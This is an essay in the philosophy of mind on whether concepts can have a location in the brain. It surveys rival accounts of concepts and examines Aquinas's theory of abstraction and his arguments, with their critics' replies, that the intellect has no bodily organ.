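# Whether Concepts Can Be Located in the Brain, and Why the Search Must First Define Them

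## What is meant by a concept, a universal and a location

Concepts are the parts from which people build thoughts. Anyone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in a thought about bats or aeroplanes. A concept applies to indefinitely many things, but people only meet particular things. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have asked how thinkers get from particular things to concepts. Neuroscientists now look for concepts with electrodes and scanners, and computer scientists look for something similar inside artificial neural networks. Whether a concept can have a place in the brain depends partly on what these researchers find and partly on what a concept is.

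A girl who has learned what a triangle is can pick out triangles from among squares and circles, whatever their size or colour. She knows that a triangle has three straight sides, can follow a proof that its angles add up to two right angles, and can think about a triangle with its corners at three distant stars. A neuroscientist trying to find the concept of a triangle in her brain might look for cells that become active when she sees one, a mental picture, or a lasting trace of her geometry lessons. A philosopher might say we should look for triangularity itself, and then doubt that it could be in a brain.

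### Universals, categories and concepts

A universal is what many individual things have in common. Triangularity is a universal, and a triangular road sign is an individual that has it. Philosophers disagree about where universals are, if they are anywhere. Plato set his Forms apart from the things people see and touch. On another view, a universal is wholly present in each of its instances, as scarlet is in every scarlet thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) mentions this view under the name of immanent universals. John Locke thought that generality belongs only to the words and ideas people make for their own use.

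If universals are located in their instances, then triangularity is in the girl's brain only if something in her brain is triangular. A triangular clump of cells would meet that condition, but it would not help her understand geometry. So anyone searching for her concept of a triangle has to look for something other than triangularity, however closely the two are related.

A category is a class of things that a person, an animal or a device sorts together or responds to in the same way, whether or not it understands what they have in common. A toy box with a triangular hole in its lid sorts triangular blocks from square ones. People can also sort without concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds of "r" and "l", but according to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing it does not require a representation of either sound that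 they could use in deliberate thinking.

A thinker who can think of things as being of a kind has a concept of that kind. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, a condition the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the sign is triangular and that the plate is round must also be able to think that the plate is triangular, even though it isn't. Concepts are also finer-grained than categories. Oderberg, in *Concepts Dualism and Human Intellect*, uses the example of "triangle" and "trilateral". A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so sorting figures by either concept would produce the same piles. But thinking of a figure as three-angled is different from thinking of it as three-sided.

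### Four accounts of what a concept is

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe three main accounts of what a concept is: a mental representation, an abstract object or an ability. In a fourth account, from the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, a concept is a form that the thinker abstracts from things.

Most cognitive scientists hold the first view. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, her beliefs contain internal symbols for Dave, Cathy, Ben and being taller, and those symbols are the concepts. Locke and Hume took them to be mostly images. In the 1970s, Jerry Fodor argued that they are more like words, in what he called a language of thought. The Open Encyclopedia's entry describes concepts as physical particulars in the thinker's brain, and perhaps body.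 Where a concept is located is then an ordinary question, even if the concept turns out to be spread over half the cortex.

The question might still have no answer in a given case. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program. People can truly say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program has that content. The tendency results from everything else the program does. If the girl's concept were like that, she could have it even if there were no single item in her brain to find.

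The account of concepts as abstract objects usually starts with Gottlob Frege. In his example, three lines, *a*, *b* and *c*, each join a corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side, and all three cross at one point. "The point where *a* and *b* cross" and "the point where *b* and *c* cross" therefore name the same point, but a person can understand both phrases without knowing that they do. Frege (1892), in *On Sense and Reference*, called the point the reference of both phrases and said that they differ in sense, which contains the way each phrase presents the point.

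A sense, for Frege, belongs to no one's mind in particular. He compared it to the image inside a telescope pointed at the Moon. The image shows the Moon from one side only, but several observers could look at it, whereas each has a retinal image of his own, which Frege compared to a private idea. (Frege himself kept the word "concept" for something else, the referents of predicates. It was later philosophers, Christopher Peacocke among them, who identified concepts with senses.)

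According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on abstract objects, the question of where the cosine function is on a given day is either senseless or has the answer "nowhere". A Fregean can say the same about the sense of "triangle". The girl's grasp of that sense might have a location, though Margolis and Laurence object that "grasping" is only a metaphor for a relation that somebody still has to explain.

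On the Aristotelian account, the girl abstracts the form shared by the triangles she has seen, leaving aside the chalk, size and position of each. The form is in the figures and also, in a different manner, in her intellect. Asking where the form is can therefore be a question about the figures or about the intellect. If it is about the intellect, the answer depends on whether the intellect has a bodily organ, and Aquinas denied that it does. Locke also used the word "abstraction", but he meant making a general idea by leaving out details. He arrived at an idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene, neither right-angled nor oblique, but "all and none of these at once". Berkeley rejected this idea, and Hume agreed with him.

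On the remaining account, the girl's concept is an ability. According to Kenny (2010), in *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour*, a person who has mastered the use of a word for something in some language has the concept of that thing. Other versions require the ability to tell triangles from other figures and to draw certain inferences about them. Kenny distinguishes an ability from the person who has it, from the occasions on which she exercises it, and from its "vehicle", the underlying state that accounts for its exercise. Similarly, a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour has a location, as do its engine and the stretch of road where it reaches that speed, but the ability is not a further part of the car. The girl is in the classroom, she exercises her ability at the blackboard, and the brain that makes it possible is in her head. Kenny calls the brain the principal vehicle of the mind but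 denies that the two are identical.

Margolis and Laurence doubt that these parties are only using one word for different things and could settle the matter by speaking of concepts-1, concepts-2 and so on. The same move would turn a dispute between rival theories of moral goodness into a dispute about words, and the people arguing over concepts do disagree about what explains thinking. The choice of account still matters a good deal for brain imaging, because a scan can help to find a representation but not a sense, which is not in the brain.

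### Types, vehicles and conceptions

A type is a repeatable pattern, and a token is one particular occurrence of it. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, counts two word types and four word tokens in a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" C. S. Peirce, who introduced the terms in 1906, observed that a page of English has about twenty tokens of "the", but that the language has only one such word, which cannot lie on any page. Most philosophers agree that types have no location, though a few dissent, at least for some types. Liebesman and Magidor, for instance, think repeatable artworks such as songs can have certain locational properties.

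The girl thinks of triangles on Monday and again on Tuesday, and her teacher thinks of them too. If concepts are representations, these are three tokens of one type. An experiment might find where Monday's token occurred. The claim that people in general have the concept of a triangle in a certain region is much stronger, because it requires tokens of the type to occur in corresponding tissue on every occasion and in every brain. Liebesman notes the same ambiguity in the claim that mental states are physical states, which can mean that every type of mental state is a type of physical state or, more weakly, that every token is a physical token. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can hold that each thought about triangles has a location without holding that all such thoughts share one.

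The distinction between types and tokens also matters to the dispute over whether concepts are mental representations or senses. Peacocke argued that there are concepts human beings will never acquire, perhaps because the sun will expand and end human life first, and that there cannot be mental representations which are in nobody's mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that an unacquired concept is a type of representation with no tokens. It follows from this reply that, if concepts are representations, the concept everybody shares is a type, and each person's brain contains a token of it.

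A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical state or pattern that carries it, and a content, which is what it is about. On a map, the inked lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In a brain, according to the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the vehicle might be the firing rate of particular neurons, a pattern across a whole population of them, or the way activity unfolds over time. (Kenny's "vehicle" is a wider notion, since what underlies an ability need not represent anything.) A vehicle that represents triangles need not be triangular, just as the word "triangle" is not. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find researchers on artificial networks using "feature" both for a component inside a network, such as a neuron, and for a property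 of the input, such as a curve. Someone who has found "the triangle feature" may therefore have learned either what a system represents or which part of it does the representing.

Two people can share a concept and believe very different things about what it applies to. A jeweller thinks of gold as a soft yellow metal that sells by the gram, while a chemist thinks of it as the element with 79 protons. They can still argue about gold because they are both thinking of the same thing. The Open Encyclopedia's entry uses "concept" for the representation that refers to gold and "conception" for the body of information a thinker uses to recognise and reason about it. A conception can be badly wrong. A man who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles must be thinking of arthritis to be mistaken about it. The girl, likewise, may believe that a triangle must rest on a flat base, while her teacher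 knows that it need not.

Psychologists have found that conceptions mix typical features, remembered examples and small theories about why things are as they are, and that people draw on different parts on different occasions. Edouard Machery concluded from this variety that there are no concepts. The entry still uses "concept" for the representation, however varied the information associated with it. Either way, brain tissue that holds the information that triangles have three sides may hold part of a conception, but this doesn't settle whether it also holds the concept.

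### Four things "located here" can mean

Even once "concept" has been defined, "the concept is located here" may mean any of four things, and "here" may refer to one cell, a region or a pattern across much of the brain.

Saying that a girl's concept of a triangle is located in certain brain tissue can mean several things. The tissue may store the concept, so that something in it lasts while she is asleep or thinking about lunch and lets her think of triangles later. Activity in the tissue may accompany her use of the concept. An observer may be able to read the concept out, predicting from recorded activity that she is thinking of a triangle. Or she may lose the concept if the tissue is damaged.

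A part of the brain can be active whenever someone uses a concept without being needed for that concept. Suppose a girl learned her shapes by tracing them, and the part of her brain that moves her hand becomes active whenever she thinks of a triangle. Damage there might paralyse her hand but leave her knowledge of geometry intact. Something similar happens with tools. The Open Encyclopedia's entry reports on patients who lack the movements and motor activity that other people show when thinking of a hammer. These patients can still name pictures of objects and say what the objects are for.

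Reading out is, if anything, easier to achieve without the rest. An engineer with a good enough recording from the girl's retina could tell whether she was looking at a triangle or a square. The engineer could do the same with a baby, who has no concept of either, and an injury to the girl's eyes would not take away either concept. A recording can also miss storage entirely. If the girl stores what she learned as connections between cells, those connections are still there at night, when the cells may be doing nothing related to triangles.

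Brain damage has the longest history as a guide to location, and neurologists saw early that it must be interpreted with care. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson wrote in 1874 that locating the damage which destroys speech and locating speech "are two different things". *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a recent review, similarly says that when an injury in one place disturbs a function, that place houses a hub for the function, but the function need not occur only there.

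An injury might stop the girl from using her concept of a triangle even though she still has it. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, draws a comparison with a person whose legs are paralysed, who cannot walk but still has legs, and imagines damage to a "thinking area" that spares the area where concepts are stored. Clinicians similarly distinguish semantic dementia, which impairs the store of information about a category, from semantic aphasia, which impairs the ability to manipulate and combine that information. Conversely, if the girl's brain held two copies of the concept, a surgeon could remove either one, find that she could still do geometry, and wrongly conclude that the removed tissue had never stored the concept.

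## How Aristotle and Aquinas explain the step from images to universals

The girl must have acquired her concept of a triangle somehow, though she has only ever seen particular triangles. Aristotle rejected Plato's separate Forms and held that people get universals from particular things, through the senses. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who adopted most of Aristotle's psychology, worked out in detail how this happens. In his account, the girl uses a series of powers, and all but the last two have organs in her body.

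Aristotle says little about how this step happens. In chapters 4 to 8 of the third book of *De Anima* ("On the Soul"), he compares the intellect to a tablet on which nothing is yet written. Something must bring it from being able to think to actually thinking, much as light turns colours that could be seen into colours that someone sees. He says that the soul never thinks without an image, and that when someone thinks of a stone, the soul contains the stone's form rather than the stone itself, but he does not explain how a form gets from the image to the intellect. Taylor, in *Thomas's Debts to Avicenna and Averroes on Cognition*, recalls that the Aristotle scholar Myles Burnyeat, pressed on this point after a lecture in 2008, denied that Aristotle's writings contain evidence of a theory of abstraction. Much of what follows is therefore Aquinas's own, or came to him from philosophers writing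 in Arabic.

### The powers that have an organ

Suppose the girl's teacher holds up a triangle of white card. According to *The Specific Powers of the Soul*, one of the questions in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, the card acts on her sight through its colour. Her eye receives the form of white without turning white, whereas her hand would become hot if it touched something hot. She sees the shape by its colour, because the edges of the card are where the white stops. Aquinas calls shape a common sensible because more than one sense can detect it; she could also feel the three corners with her fingers.

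If the card falls on the desk with a slap, the girl can't relate the white to the noise by sight alone, because she can't see noises. (Aquinas's own example is telling white from sweet.) Comparing two things requires a power that perceives both, so Aquinas adds an inner power called the common sense, which is different from common sense in the everyday meaning of good judgment. Through this power, she is also aware that she is seeing.

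When the teacher puts the card away, the girl can still picture it. Aquinas credits this to imagination, which he calls a treasury of forms, and he gives a physical reason for separating it from the common sense. He reasons that moist things take an impression easily but soon lose it, while dry things take one with difficulty but keep it, so one power must receive forms and another must keep them. The physics is out of date, but the argument shows that he thought bodily material limits what these powers can do. People can also recombine what they have stored. Someone who has seen gold and mountains can picture a golden mountain, and the girl can picture a triangle as tall as her school.

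Aquinas says that a sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives that the wolf is dangerous, which it can't do by sight alone, and not because the wolf's colour or shape is ugly. He calls the power that perceives this in animals the estimative power, and says that it works by instinct. Human beings have the same power in a more perfect form, the cogitative power or "particular reason", which they use to compare individual cases. The girl might notice that this card, like yesterday's, has a corner sharp enough to scratch with. Memory stores such findings, as imagination stores colours and shapes, and also gives her a sense of the past.

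All of these powers have bodily organs. Aquinas reports that physicians place the cogitative power in the middle of the head. He was drawing on a list of inner senses from the Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna, who, according to the Sixth Sense Reader, put the common sense and imagination in the front ventricle of the brain, the cogitative and estimative powers in the middle one, and memory in the rear. The ventricles are fluid-filled cavities, and researchers no longer look for memory there. But Aquinas needs only the claim that each power works through some part of the body, and a better map of the brain would not undermine that claim.

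The result is a phantasm. De Haan points out in *Aquinas on Perceiving, Thinking, Understanding, and Cognizing Individuals* that Aquinas usually uses the word for what imagination, memory and the cogitative power produce together, and seldom for the product of imagination alone. The girl's phantasm of the card may therefore include what she has learned from handling it as well as how it looks. It is still a likeness of an individual thing, and it is located in her head.

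### The powers that have none

Aquinas held that a phantasm can't produce a concept by itself. Colours can act on the eye because both are material. The phantasm also exists in a bodily organ, but he believed the intellect has no organ for the phantasm to act on. A concept therefore also requires something more active, which he calls the agent intellect. The phantasm provides the material, and in *Summa Theologiae* he calls knowledge from the senses "in a way the material cause" of understanding, roughly as clay is the material cause of a pot.

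The girl also has a possible intellect, which is Aristotle's blank tablet. By the power of the agent intellect, it takes on a likeness of what the card is, without a likeness of anything that makes it this card and no other. The likeness is the intelligible species. ("Species" here means a form or likeness and has nothing to do with biology.)

How much the girl leaves out depends on what she is thinking about. In *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that someone who understands what a human being is leaves out this flesh and these bones but keeps flesh and bones in general, since having them is part of being human. The girl can leave out more when she thinks of a triangle, because a triangle doesn't have to be made of card, or of anything with a particular colour, temperature or hardness. She only has to think of something extended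 that has the shape. Pasnau, in *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, infers that Aquinas must deny that anyone can conceive of a curve in truly empty space, and the same would apply to a triangle.

Aquinas holds that abstraction does not misrepresent triangles, even though it leaves out the size and material that every real triangle has. He compares it to thinking about an apple's colour while paying no attention to the apple. The mistake would be to judge that the colour exists apart from the apple.

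When the girl does geometry, she thinks about triangles by means of her intelligible species, not about the species itself. Aquinas argues that if people understood only the species in their own minds, every science would be about minds and nobody could ever be wrong. A sick man who finds honey bitter and a healthy man who finds it sweet would both be right, because each would be judging only his own sensation. The girl can think about the species itself only by reflecting on her own thinking.

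Aquinas holds that when the girl is not using the species, it stays in her possible intellect "habitually", ready for use. In his earliest major work, Aquinas had assigned this storage to a separate intellective memory, as Cory shows in *Aquinas's Early View of Intellective Memory in the Commentary on the Sentences*. On his mature view, the girl stores her images of triangles in her brain and what she understands about triangles in a power that has no organ.

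Once she has the species, she can form a definition, such as "a plane figure with three straight sides". Aquinas says that the word "triangle" signifies this definition, so it is the closest thing in his account to a concept in the ordinary sense. Modern interpreters often use "concept" for the species instead. Brower and Brower-Toland (2008) do so in *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, though they note that Aquinas had a separate term, *conceptus*, for a further class of representations. The girl can then join concepts in judgements and reason from one judgement to the next. She needs this reasoning to learn that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, because having the species doesn't give her that knowledge.

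### Why thinking still needs images

The girl still needs her phantasms after she has abstracted from them. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that nobody in this life thinks without them, even about things they already know, and he gives two pieces of evidence. First, injuries to the organs of imagination or memory, as in frenzy and lethargy, stop people from thinking about what they used to understand, which would not happen if the intellect could work without those powers. Second, people trying to understand something find themselves forming images to serve as examples, which is why good teachers supply examples.

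Aquinas explains this by saying that human beings are suited to understand natures that exist in individual material things. Triangularity exists only in triangles, so to understand it completely the girl must consider it as existing in some triangle, which only sense and imagination can present to her. There are no images of truth or God, but people understand even these by comparison with bodies they can picture. Activity in the girl's visual cortex whenever she thought about geometry would therefore be roughly what Aquinas expected.

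Interpreters disagree about what Aquinas meant by "turning" to phantasms, and Cory (2013) sets out several readings in *What Is an Intellectual "Turn"?*. Pasnau takes it to be the familiar experience of searching for examples and pictures. Norman Kretzmann takes it to be a permanent orientation of the intellect, which we don't have to repeat for each thought. Kenny takes Aquinas to mean that abstract thought is impossible without accompanying mental pictures. Cory traces the idea to Avicenna and the anonymous Arabic *Liber de causis*, and argues that turning is a kind of dependence that also directs attention. On her reading, an abstract thought refers back to the image it came from, so a person uses intellect and imagination together to attend to a single object, such as the graniteness of a boulder.

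The girl also depends on phantasms when she thinks about a particular triangle. Her intelligible species does not distinguish one card from another, so Aquinas says that she knows this card through her intellect only indirectly, by going back from the species to the phantasm. Some of his medieval critics found this indefensible, since people obviously think about individuals. De Haan replies that Aquinas denied only that the possible intellect can do this alone, and that a human being has other powers to use with it. When a driver reasons that triangular signs are warnings and that this sign is triangular, she gets the general premise from her possible intellect and the particular one from her cogitative power.

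### A nature that is neither one nor many

In chapter 3 of *On Being and Essence*, Aquinas argues that humanity in itself is neither one nor many, and the same reasoning applies to the triangularity that the girl understands. If being many were part of what it is to be a triangle, no single card could be a triangle, and if being one were part of it, there could be only one triangle in the world. The nature of a triangle includes having three straight sides, but not how many things have that nature. It is individual in each triangle and universal only in the intellect, where a single thought applies to all triangles.

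Aquinas thinks each triangle has its own triangularity. Pasnau quotes an early work in which Aquinas says that two white things have no single whiteness in common, but each has its own, and the two are alike. People add universality when they apply one thought to many things, so what they can truly say of a kind may not be true of its members. In his commentary on *De Anima*, reprinted in *Aquinas on Immateriality*, he observes that Socrates is a man, and man is a species, but Socrates is not a species. In the same way, the card is a triangle, and the triangle is a kind of figure, but the card is not a kind of figure.

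Aquinas again uses the example of an apple to explain where the universal is. Someone sees the apple's colour without perceiving its smell. The colour exists only in the apple, but the person can perceive it without the smell because the sense of sight contains a likeness of the colour and not of the smell. Similarly, the triangularity that the girl understands exists only in particular triangles, but her intellect lets her understand it apart from any of them.

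Everything in the phantasm, then, is individual. She can't find a universal there to copy, just as she can't find a colour in the apple that exists apart from its smell. Aquinas says that no form passes from the phantasm to the intellect in the way that a body moves from one place to another. But the nature must still be present in what she senses. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, which Pasnau also quotes, Aquinas insists that if the senses took in only what belongs to the individual, and in no way the universal nature in it, they could never give rise to universal knowledge.

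### How much the cogitative power can grasp

The cogitative power, which has an organ, may already pick up this common nature. Aquinas writes that it "apprehends the individual as existing under a common nature" (quoted in Barker, *The Cogitative Power*). Peghaire (1943), in *A Forgotten Sense, the Cogitative According to St. Thomas Aquinas*, gives it the same role. Moser (2009), in *St. Thomas Aquinas and John Haldane on Knowledge of Material Things*, argues that the universal nature is in a way present even at the level of sense through this power. On this reading, the girl uses her brain to see the card as a triangle, not just as a patch of white with edges.

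De Haan makes a related point with Aristotle's example of a pale man named Diares. Strictly speaking, the eye takes in only the white of his skin and features such as his shape and movement, but people see Diares. According to Aquinas, they do this by using another power at the same moment as sight, which may be the intellect or the cogitative power. People perceive most of what they attend to in daily life this way, including food, drink, animals and one another.

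Aquinas also says that every sensory power knows only particulars. The two statements are compatible if seeing this card as a triangle falls short of thinking about triangles in general. It is unclear how much the cogitative power contributes by itself. Aquinas says that it is better in human beings than in other animals because it is close to universal reason and benefits from a kind of overflow from it. This suggests that the girl may see the card as a triangle because she already has the concept. If so, seeing it that way can't explain how she got the concept. But if she can notice the likeness between triangles before she has the concept, then an organ in the head is enough to group them into a category, and she needs the intellect only to form the concept.

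### What the agent intellect does to a phantasm

Readers have also found it hard to say what the agent intellect contributes. Aquinas adopts Aristotle's comparison with light, and himself raises the objection that light adds something to colours but takes nothing out of them. He answers that the agent intellect both illuminates phantasms, making them suitable for abstraction, and abstracts species from them. If abstracting means taking a form out of the phantasm, this conflicts with his denial that any form passes from the phantasm to the intellect. If it means making a new likeness, we still need an explanation of why the girl ends up with a likeness of triangles and not of white things.

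Pasnau takes abstraction to be selective attention. The girl attends to what the card is and ignores the rest, and he finds nothing in Aquinas that further explains how she does this. Peter Geach denied in 1957 that Aquinas believed in this sort of abstraction. Pasnau thinks Geach did so mainly because he was convinced that no such theory could work. Pasnau thinks the texts count against Geach, but he concedes that attention alone achieves little. Nobody looks at a dog and immediately grasps what it is to be a dog. People start with very general concepts, such as being, and reach finer ones by reasoning and by returning repeatedly to phantasms. Aquinas does hold that people know the more general before the less general, and he repeats Aristotle's observation that small children call all men "father" before they learn to tell them apart.

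Other interpreters give the agent intellect a larger role. Smit (2001), in *Aquinas's Abstractionism*, holds that it puts phantasms in order so that it can produce species that are accurate likenesses of material things, and that this power comes from sharing in the divine light. Cory has proposed an "active principle model", which the University of Notre Dame's *Therese Cory* summarises with the example of a dog called Fido. Fido affects an observer's senses, starting a chain of actions that ends, with the help of an intellectual light, in the concept "dog". Smit's reading explains more than Pasnau's because it gives people a reason to trust abstraction to get natures right, but it also requires them to accept the theology.

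Even if scholars agreed on how the girl acquires her species, they would still have to explain what makes it a species of triangles. One common answer is that it has the same form as triangles. Moser describes a version defended by the philosopher John Haldane, in which one and the same form exists naturally in the thing and "intentionally" in the mind. Brower and Brower-Toland reject this as a reading of Aquinas. A kettle on a fire takes on the form of heat without representing heat, and a person can think about heat without getting hot, so having a form in the ordinary way is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing it. In their view, Aquinas treats the special likeness between a species and its object as basic, rather than analysing it as sameness of form plus a special way of having the form. They accept that his theory then faces the same challenges as any theory that treats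 aboutness as irreducible.

If Pasnau is right, and Brower and Brower-Toland are too, Aquinas does not explain how the girl singles out what triangles have in common or what makes her thought a thought of triangles. In that case, his description of abstraction gives neuroscientists no mechanism to look for. It also gives no reason to think that an organ could not perform abstraction, so Aquinas needed a separate argument for that claim.

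## Aquinas's argument that the intellect has no bodily organ

Aquinas argued several times that the intellect has no bodily organ. In an early commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, then the standard theology textbook, he gives three reasons: the intellect can think about every kind of body, it understands universals, and it understands itself. *Aquinas on the Materiality of the Human Soul* (Klima 2009) translates the passage. On self-understanding, Aquinas follows Avicenna in arguing that an organ must come between a power and what it perceives, as the eye comes between sight and colours, and that nothing can come between a power and itself. A materialist can reply that one part of the brain may track another, which would be enough to explain the patchy knowledge most people have of their own thinking.

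In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas bases separate arguments on the intellect's range and its grasp of universals. He held that whatever can act without a body can also exist without one, so his case that the human soul outlives the body depends partly on showing that the intellect has no organ.

### The argument from range

In the second article of *The Essence of the Human Soul*, one of the questions in the *Summa*, Aquinas argues roughly as follows:

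1. By means of the intellect, a human being can know the natures of all bodies.
2. Whatever can know certain things has none of them in its own nature, because what it had by nature would get in the way of its knowing the others.
3. Every body, and so every bodily organ, has some definite nature.
4. Therefore the intellect is not a body, and it does not understand by means of a bodily organ.

Aquinas offers two comparisons. A sick man with a bitter fluid on his tongue can't taste anything sweet, because everything seems bitter to him. A liquid in a coloured glass vase seems to have the colour of the glass. He uses the vase to argue that even if the intellect were not itself a body, a bodily organ it worked through would colour whatever it tried to understand. Aristotle had reasoned the same way in *De Anima* III.4.

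Some earlier philosophers had thought the opposite, that the soul must be made of the ingredients of all bodies to know all bodies. Aquinas replied that a knower only has to be able to take on a likeness of what it knows, as the pupil of the eye can take on colours it doesn't already have.

The sick man's tongue fails because it is coated with something bitter, and bitterness is one of the qualities that tongues detect. Having a nature isn't what makes it fail, since a healthy tongue is warm, wet and made of muscle, and it can taste sugar. Aquinas therefore has to show that an organ's nature would interfere with understanding in the way that the bitter coating interferes with taste. An organ's nature often doesn't interfere like that, even when it includes a quality the organ detects. A hand has a temperature and can still feel that a bath is hot. Its own temperature affects how the water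 feels, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand, but it doesn't make everything feel the same.

Having a nature also doesn't always prevent something from knowing that nature. A book made of paper and ink can have a chapter on how people make paper and ink. Neurologists have learned a great deal about neurons, and it isn't obvious that using neurons to do so would have stopped them.

*Aquinas on Immateriality*, a handout by Klima, gives a more careful version of the argument. Suppose that a thinker represents things by taking on different internal states, as photographic film represents a scene by darkening in different places. Film that was permanently dark all over would record the same thing whatever stood in front of it. Likewise, if the intellect can represent every material nature, its own nature can't fix it in any one of the states it uses to represent them. Klima argues that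 the intellect is therefore immaterial, whether or not these states belong to the same range as the natures they represent. If they do, the intellect can't have a material nature of its own. If they don't, they lie outside the range of all material natures and so are immaterial.

Pasnau objected that the intellect's states could be material without being natures like those of a stone or a cow. A shade of grey on a piece of film is a feature of a material thing, which Aquinas would call an accident, rather than a nature of that sort. Yet sufficiently elaborate patterns of grey could stand for any nature. Klima replied that people can think about such features too. The intellect's states would then have to represent themselves as well as everything else, and a brain with a finite number of states would run out of them. But this assumes that everything a person can think of needs its own state.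 Twenty-six letters can be combined to write the name of anything in English, including the word "letter". A brain could form only finitely many combinations in a lifetime, but a person has only finitely many thoughts in that time.

Klima also offered an argument based on Bertrand Russell's paradox about sets. It concerns the concept of all concepts that do not represent themselves. This concept would represent itself only if it did not, and Klima concluded that it must lie outside material things. But making the concept immaterial does not remove the paradox, because the same contradiction follows.

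Aquinas takes it as clear that people can know the natures of all bodies, but this premise also needs more support than he gives it. If the girl's intellect had an organ that kept her from grasping certain natures, she might never find out. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and most people don't notice it. A defender of the argument would need a reason to think that human understanding has no such gaps, and would have to identify something in every possible organ that would distort thought as the coloured glass distorts the look of the liquid.

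### The argument from universality

In the fifth article of the same question, Aquinas argues from the way in which people understand things:

1. A knower knows a thing by having the thing's form.
2. The intellect knows a stone simply as a stone, not as this stone or that one.
3. So the intellect has the form of a stone without whatever would make it the form of one particular stone.
4. Anything that receives a form receives it in its own manner, and matter makes the forms that it receives individual.
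5. So if the intellect contained matter, it would know only individual things, as the senses do.
6. Therefore the intellect contains no matter.

Aquinas thinks that if the girl received the form of a triangle in an organ, as her eye receives the shape of the card, she could not have a thought that applies to every triangle.

Aquinas may not have meant to prove this much in the fifth article. O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, argues that the article shows only that the soul is a form, rather than a compound of form and matter. A dog's soul is immaterial in that sense, and so is the shape of a bronze sphere, though the shape does not survive if the bronze is melted. On this reading, the argument is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and only the argument about range could count against that view. O'Callaghan reports that Haldane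 considers the argument about range beyond repair. But in his commentary on the *Sentences*, Aquinas writes that understanding concerns universals, whereas a bodily organ can receive only likenesses of individuals. So he did believe that universality rules out an organ, whatever he was trying to prove in the *Summa*.

### The content fallacy

Pasnau accuses Aquinas of the "content fallacy", confusing facts about a thought's content with facts about the form the thought takes in the mind. The mistake is to assume that a representation has the characteristics of what it represents. In O'Callaghan's example, a painting of a pipe does not smoke, although it represents something that does. Joseph Novak had made a similar charge in 1987.

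Suppose the girl's textbook defines a triangle as a plane figure with three straight sides. The printed definition is ink in one place on one page of her copy. The paper has made the ink marks individual, as Aquinas would expect, yet the definition applies to all triangles. So even if matter makes whatever it receives individual, Aquinas still has to show that an individual state of matter can only be about an individual.

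Aquinas can't rule out universal content in a brain state just because the state is individual. Each of the girl's thoughts about triangles is an individual act too, and Aquinas agrees that each human being has his or her own soul. So he must accept that individual acts of an individual soul can have universal content. If brain states can't, the reason must be something else about matter.

Haldane accepts that Aquinas committed the fallacy, but tries to save the conclusion by denying that thoughts have vehicles distinct from their contents. If a thought is its content, and the content is immaterial, the thought must be immaterial too. O'Callaghan objects that this proves too much. Part of the content of the concept of a dog is that dogs can bark, so the girl's thought about dogs should also be able to bark. Haldane could reply that barking belongs to dogs and universality belongs to the concept,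 but then he would be distinguishing the vehicle from the content again.

*Comments on John Haldane's "The Soul"*, by Pruss, argues that Haldane's premise that no materially instantiated property is universal is ambiguous. If it means that no property with material instances is a universal, it is false, because horseness is a universal and Alexander the Great's horse Bucephalus was a material instance of it. If it means that no material thing is a universal, it is true, but it is relevant to thinking only if universals are literally constituents of thinking. A materialist can say that thinking merely represents them. Pruss, who is sympathetic to Haldane's conclusion, answers that theories of representation have well-known problems.

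O'Callaghan defends Aquinas differently. He points out that, for Aquinas, the girl is thinking about the nature of triangles, which exists in particular triangles, and not about an immaterial universal. When she thinks about dogs, the object of her thought includes flesh and bones in general. If Aquinas had transferred the characteristics of the object to the thought, he would have concluded that the thought was made of matter in general, which is absurd. O'Callaghan also finds it ironic that Aquinas accused the Platonists of making the reverse mistake, by inferring that the things people think about must be universal because people think in a universal way.

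This answers the charge as Novak and Pasnau put it. Aquinas argues from how the intellect knows a stone, not from any immateriality in the stone. But the printed definition still poses a difficulty, because it too is about triangles in general, not any particular one. Aquinas needs to explain why ink can represent triangles in general if brain tissue can't.

### Klima's defence

Klima tries to supply the reason. He accepts that written words are material signs with universal meanings, but says they get their universality from concepts. The ink in the textbook applies to all triangles only because English readers connect it, by convention, with a concept they already have. Concepts come from the action of things on the senses, not from convention, and Klima argues that a material representation that arises this way can represent only individuals.

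He begins with how the senses pick out an individual. Two cards may be exactly alike, but the girl can see that there are two because one is here and the other there. Each card acts on a particular part of her retina, so the layout of the active cells encodes the layout of what is in front of her. The spatial and temporal features of the organ therefore carry the information that makes her perception a perception of this card. To form a concept, her intellect has to remove that information. Klima thinks it could not do so in a medium with spatial and temporal features of its own, since such a medium would go on encoding information about individuals. He concludes that the medium must have no dimensions and so must be immaterial.

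Klima sets out Aquinas's argument in twelve steps. He says the crucial premise is that the senses can represent the size, shape and position of things only by corresponding spatial and temporal features of their own. He grants that this may not be logically necessary, but suggests that it is naturally necessary. Even that is open to doubt, because a camera's memory card can store a picture of a triangle as a string of numbers, and nothing on the card has to be laid out like a triangle.

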